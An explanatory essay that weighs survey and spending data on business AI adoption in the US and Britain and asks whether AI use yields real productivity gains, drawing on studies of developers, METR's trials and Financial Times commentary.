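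These figures describe Ramp's customers, who are not typical of American businesses. Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of the company's venture-backed customers paid for AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) summarises the September figure as "more than half of all businesses", although the title of the underlying data series refers to "Ramp businesses". It also notes that the index leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software. Ramp's unusual mix of customers probably pushes its rate above the national one, while leaving out free tools pulls it down. The trend in Ramp's figures is more useful than their level, as long as its mix of customers stays much the same.

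Monthly spending on AI by businesses on Ramp quadrupled between February 2025 and February 2026, while the share of them paying for it rose by less than half in the year to March. Unless Ramp gained a great many customers, most of the increase in spending must have come from firms each spending more.

However, higher spending is not always a sign of useful work. Ramp describes "tokenmaxxing", in which employees use as many tokens (the small units of text AI companies bill for) as they can. Several technology companies rank their staff by how many tokens they use.

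### Why executives report much higher use

The BTOS put adoption at 18 per cent, but the survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues put it at 69 per cent. The executive survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, at almost the same time as the Census Bureau's special questions. Its figure for American firms alone was 78 per cent. Allen took the same rate from a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, a partner in Yotzov and colleagues' project.

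The Atlanta Fed's survey samples larger firms than the BTOS and weights its result by employment. Firms with at least 250 employees gave 27 per cent of its responses, compared with 2.2 per cent in the BTOS. Allen thinks these differences explain a considerable share of the gap. But when the Census Bureau weighted the BTOS by employment, the rate was only 32 per cent, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap.

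Some of that is probably due to how use is defined. Yotzov and colleagues count a firm as using AI if it uses at least one of several technologies, including text generation, image creation and data processing with machine learning. An executive who answered no to a general question about AI might recognise one of these as something the firm uses.

The surveys also differ in who answers them. Yotzov's respondents are mostly chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers, who may know more about their firm than whoever answers the Census Bureau's emailed survey. But Allen warns that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Executives who take part in a central bank's survey may also run better-managed firms than those who ignore it.

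Asking firms about individual technologies does not by itself produce such high rates. The ONS, Britain's statistical office, also asks this way, and in June 2026 it found that 49 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used at least one. Several months earlier, Yotzov and colleagues had put the figure for British firms at 71 per cent. Much of that difference is probably due to who answers for each firm, or to which firms are willing to respond.

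Despite this higher rate, more than 90 per cent of the executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89 per cent said the same of productivity, measured as sales per employee. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent and reduce employment by 0.7 per cent. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

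Only 75 per cent of the executives expected their firm to be using AI within three years, compared with the 69 per cent whose firms already were. If they are right, this adoption rate will soon stop rising.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on Census Bureau data, finds that 57 per cent of firms using AI did so in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing. It also finds that employees used AI for their tasks in 23 per cent of firms, while only 18 per cent of firms used it in a business function. Some staff evidently started using AI before their employer did, or at least before their employer counted it as the firm's use. Tabarrok reports that 95.7 per cent of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, compared with 94.6 per cent two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

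### Adoption by British firms

British official figures show steady growth, and the question behind them did not change as disruptively as the American one. The ONS found that use of AI among firms with at least ten employees rose from about 12 per cent in September 2023 to about 35 per cent in June 2026. The rate was 28 per cent for smaller firms. It varied more by industry, from 13 per cent in construction to 58 per cent in information and communication.

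An earlier survey for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave a much lower figure. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, and IFF Research surveyed 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025 and found that 16 per cent used AI and 80 per cent neither used it nor planned to. A year later the ONS found higher use even among the smallest firms, so either many businesses changed their minds quickly or the two surveys counted different things. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published a new edition, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, in October 2026. It also covers how many staff use AI, how often they use it and how much firms spend on it.

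The ONS has also begun to measure how heavily firms use AI. While the share of firms using AI almost tripled, the average number of AI technologies at each adopting firm rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. The average is only a rough guide to this, because a firm can rely heavily on a single chatbot. When the ONS asked adopters directly in June 2026, only 10 per cent of those with at least ten employees said they used AI extensively, and 15 per cent said that more than half their staff used it in their daily work.

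## Whether wide use of AI produces matching value

Most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said their firm used AI, and most also said it had not yet changed productivity. Burn-Murdoch discussed this gap in his June 2026 Financial Times column, *How much value is AI really creating?* He distinguished between how much people use AI, how much more work they produce with it, and how much that work is worth. His main evidence came from software developers, whose work leaves a record at every stage.

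### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Burn-Murdoch highlighted their findings that, after adopting AI tools, developers created or edited almost 300 per cent more files, submitted 150 per cent more pieces of work for review, and published about 30 per cent more releases (finished versions of a program).

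An increase of "almost 300 per cent" means developers handled nearly four times as many files. The table gives all the estimates. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents complete an assigned task on their own.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, as a multiple |
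|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Work submitted for review | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No estimate | 1.3 |

The multiples come from adding up separate estimates for different groups of developers. The autocomplete users adopted that tool in 2022 and the agent users adopted theirs in 2025, so no one followed the same group from using no AI to using all three tools.

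The averages also give each developer equal weight, however little they code. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers but by 62 per cent among the most active quarter, who had been making about three-quarters of all commits. Weighting each group by its earlier output lowers the average rise from 109 per cent to roughly 70 per cent.

Burn-Murdoch wrote that the gain shrank fivefold between submitted work and releases. Part of that drop comes from how the researchers counted. Autonomous agents account for almost half the rise in submitted work, but they have no release figure because they cannot publish software themselves. Without them, the gain falls from 76 per cent in submitted work to 30 per cent in releases, a factor of two and a half. The real drop may be between these two factors, since the sample used for the interactive agents'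 release figure includes people who also used autonomous ones.

The release estimate is the least certain. It covers only developers who had published something in the weeks before they adopted the tool, and it varies from 29 per cent for users of Anthropic's Claude Code to almost nothing for users of OpenAI's Codex.

The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, and compared the two for 30 weeks. This was not an experiment, and people may take up a new tool just as they are getting busy, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To check for this, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro showed no lasting increase in commits, while adopters of Docker, which packages software, showed a lasting increase of 23 per cent. Busy periods could therefore explain some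 of the increase in coding, but not most of it.

Burn-Murdoch turned last from how many apps were released to whether they found customers. New iPhone apps rose from at most 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, yet the total use of each month's new apps stayed roughly flat. Demirer and his colleagues followed each app for only three months, and for Apple they counted ratings because they could not see downloads. Burn-Murdoch added that most new apps fail to find even a modest audience. That is true of Apple's store, where 86 per cent of new apps got fewer than ten ratings, but the figure was already about 79 per cent before the surge. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which might account for much of the value.

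### Why the gains shrink

In the model that Demirer and colleagues use to explain the pattern, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as checking code. If extra code is a poor substitute for that effort, much of the gain disappears at each step. They fitted the model to the autocomplete figures. With their best-fitting values, if output at one stage rises to *A* times its old level, output at the next rises to

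1 ÷ ∛(0.75/*A*³ + 0.25)

times its old level. However large *A* becomes, the result never exceeds 1.59. Applied five times, from lines of code to releases, the formula turns autocomplete's 228 per cent increase in code into a 9 per cent increase in releases, close to the 10 per cent the researchers observed. An unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10 per cent. On this account, a tool that only writes code faster has almost nothing left to add, and agents do better because they also help with later stages. The researchers call the model highly stylised, so the ceiling is an illustration and not a forecast.

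Chen and Stratton (2026) found a similar loss in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, which used records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents increased lines of code by 30 per cent and submissions for review by 23 per cent. The number of tasks that firms completed and put into use did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. Reviews took longer, and reviewers made more comments and sent more code back for revision. The use of companies' own records addresses one doubt about the GitHub study, which covered only public projects.

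### Burn-Murdoch's verdict

"I suspect both camps are correct," Burn-Murdoch concluded, referring to sceptics who say companies waste a lot of AI and enthusiasts who say the tools are powerful. He thinks companies get modest gains because they have put new tools into structures that don't suit them, and that those frictions "will only ease over time".

As an example of waste, Burn-Murdoch cited Uber, which had spent its 2026 AI budget in about three months and planned to move much of its use to cheaper models. He also cited research on legal work in which open-source agents, with occasional advice from a top-end model, gave better results at much lower cost. The Financial Times' *‘We created a monster’*, a news report from the same month, adds that Uber capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month per AI tool. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect AI usage to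 useful new features. Walmart, Cisco, Meta and Amazon were also limiting AI use.

The clearest evidence of waste comes from Amazon, which told staff to stop using AI for its own sake after engineers ran agents merely to climb an internal leaderboard. An overspent budget is weaker evidence, because a change in pricing can raise the bill without the work becoming any less useful. At Workato, a software company, the bill rose sevenfold on the day Anthropic switched it to charging by volume.

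There is good evidence that organisations hold back the gains, since Chen and Stratton observed work queuing at review. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that Demirer blames workflows designed before AI and recommends smaller teams, with more people moved to the later stages. Burn-Murdoch extended this explanation to the market for apps, but the paper is more cautious there. It does not establish whether new apps went unused because people had not discovered them or because they were worse. If nobody wants the apps, reorganising companies would not create demand for them.

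Burn-Murdoch based his optimism on the history of electricity in factories. Factory owners at first replaced a giant steam engine with a giant electric motor and left the machinery where it was, and productivity rose only modestly. Productivity boomed decades later, when engineers gave each workstation its own small motor and could rearrange the factory floor. The comparison shows that large gains can follow a long delay, but not that AI will follow the same course, because people choose electricity as the precedent knowing that it succeeded.

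### Whether AI companies show what others could gain

Burn-Murdoch saw an early sign of the same process at Anthropic and OpenAI, companies built around AI whose usage, revenue and productivity were growing very fast. Their revenue is poor evidence for this, because some of it comes from customers such as Uber, whose spending on AI he calls inefficient.

Their productivity is more relevant, and researchers have since tried to measure it at Anthropic. The company reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated the effect on research output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else sped up, output would rise by a factor of 2.8, the square root of eight, under a standard economic model. He lowered this to about 2.5 to allow for wordier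 code and for programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on the method. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, as they disclose in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

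These findings support Burn-Murdoch's claim that a company built around AI can gain a lot. They also suggest that such a company still has bottlenecks, since eight times as much code accompanied perhaps twice the progress. Anthropic is an unusually favourable case because its staff build the tools they use. Much of METR's evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and an insurer settling disputed claims has fewer such tasks.

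### What would count against the forecast

Burn-Murdoch gave no date for his prediction that frictions will ease, so any disappointing result can be attributed to companies that have not reorganised yet.

So far the friction near the end of the process seems to have grown. With autocomplete, submitted work rose by 11 per cent and releases by 10 per cent, but with interactive agents the rises were 65 and 20 per cent. A much larger share of the extra work therefore went unreleased. This counts against the word "only", though it doesn't refute a long-run forecast.

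A fair test would compare firms founded around AI agents with older firms in the same business that have the same tools. If, after several years, the new firms still lost as much between writing code and releasing it, poor organisation would be a weak explanation. The tools must be the same because Demirer and his colleagues expect the gap to narrow for another reason, as AI takes over review and other later stages. Better tools could then make the forecast come true even if no firm had reorganised.

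### What workers think AI adds to their work

A month before the column on Demirer's study, Burn-Murdoch had approached value through workers' own estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including software engineers, researchers and managers. The typical respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR suspected that speed exaggerates the benefit, because people use AI for extras they would once have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard to accompany a report. So it also asked about value, in three ways:

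- how many copies of you, without AI, your team would need to replace you;
- how long last month's work, or work of equal value, would have taken you without AI;
- what fraction of your current value you could deliver if AI tools became unavailable.

In the Financial Times newsletter, Burn-Murdoch reported results of around 2x for value and 1.6x for the question about losing the tools. METR's medians for the three questions run from 1.4x to 2x, so his 1.6x is presumably another kind of average. Someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's work should be able to deliver half their current value without it, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the answers to those two questions.

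Burn-Murdoch treated all these figures as upper bounds. METR had examined seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Burn-Murdoch added that coding-heavy jobs suit AI better than most office work, so other workers would probably gain less. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, which is another reason for caution.

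He then answered two of the questions himself. He guessed that without AI a month's work would take him an extra week, and that he could deliver about 80 per cent of his current value. Both answers imply a boost of about 25 per cent. But he thought only three days of that extra week were critical to the quality of his work, and that readers might not have missed the rest. Counting only those three days would cut his estimate to 15 per cent, assuming a month of 20 working days.

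### METR's trial and its sequels

Burn-Murdoch's distrust of self-reports goes back to a trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which 16 experienced developers could use AI only on randomly chosen tasks. They believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with it. Platformer's *The AI productivity paradox* notes that they mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

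METR began another trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) called the results an unreliable signal in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. According to METR (2026), developers from the original trial appeared 18 per cent faster with AI and new recruits 4 per cent faster, though neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. This probably removed the tasks where AI helped most, so the true gain was likely larger. In his May newsletter, Burn-Murdoch mentioned the earlier slowdown but not these results, which METR had published in February.

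METR's later work suggests larger effects, but their size remains uncertain. METR (2026) examined records of seven of its own staff using Claude Code in January 2026 and estimated that they completed the tasks they gave it 1.5 to 13 times faster. It called this a soft upper bound on their real gain. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold speed-up compares two models on a single task, and nobody in the pilot worked without AI.

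### O'Connor's objection

Sarah O'Connor replied in the May newsletter that individual productivity isn't a very meaningful measure for anyone who works in a company. She wrote that organisations are "interdependent systems", so the value workers add does not depend on them alone and they cannot easily see it.

She cited data on 22,000 developers from Faros, a software development platform. Developers using AI wrote more code and started more projects, but their work then took longer to get through every later stage. Software failed after release three times as often as it did where AI use was low. Teams that had performed well before AI suffered the same decline. AI may not have caused all of these problems, because teams that use it heavily may differ from others in other ways. But the delays match what Chen and Stratton found at review. If one developer saves an hour and a colleague spends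 an extra hour checking the result, a survey of the first developer will record a gain even though the company has saved no time.

In his June column, Burn-Murdoch came close to her position. He used releases and downloads instead of workers' estimates, and blamed the shortfall on the organisation around the worker.

### From messy tasks to demand and regulation

A year earlier, in a 2025 column for the Financial Times, he had explained AI's limited effects differently. He compared American employment trends in occupations that researchers considered at high risk from AI. The numbers of accounting clerks, insurance underwriters, travel agents and legal secretaries had stayed within their usual range. Only writers and software developers had seen employment fall sharply below trend over two years, while other jobs in computing, publishing and marketing showed no such drop.

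His explanation drew on METR's finding that AI struggled with long or "messy" tasks, even ones people might find easy. A travel agent handles several streams of information and customers who change their minds. A copywriter or programmer, he argued, more often gets a self-contained assignment, and many are freelancers whom a client can replace without a formal redundancy. He expected the protection for messier jobs to be temporary, giving administrative assistants perhaps "a year or two's head start".

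By April 2026 he put much less weight on what AI could do. His "jobpocalypse" column for the Financial Times, which used web developers and radiologists as examples, stressed demand and regulation instead. He contrasted software with manufacturing, where the economist James Bessen has shown that demand for most goods is largely satisfied, so more productive factories tend to employ fewer people. Indirect effects can matter even more. Bank teller jobs survived the cash machine but were lost when smartphones removed the reason to visit a branch. Online shopping cut jobs in stores and created them in warehouses.

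The two explanations are compatible, but AI agents have weakened the earlier one. An autonomous coding agent can now take a described problem, find the relevant files, run tests and submit a solution, which is a longer and messier job than the exam-style questions of 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. If messiness was the main protection for office jobs, that protection should be weakening, and the shorter version of Burn-Murdoch's head start has already ended. A better model doesn't automatically weaken the limits imposed by demand, regulation and slow-moving organisations.

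The employment evidence is not yet enough to choose between them. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in total employment at firms that adopted agents, and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent. Their estimate for engineers alone was much less precise, and a fall of up to 13.8 per cent remains possible.
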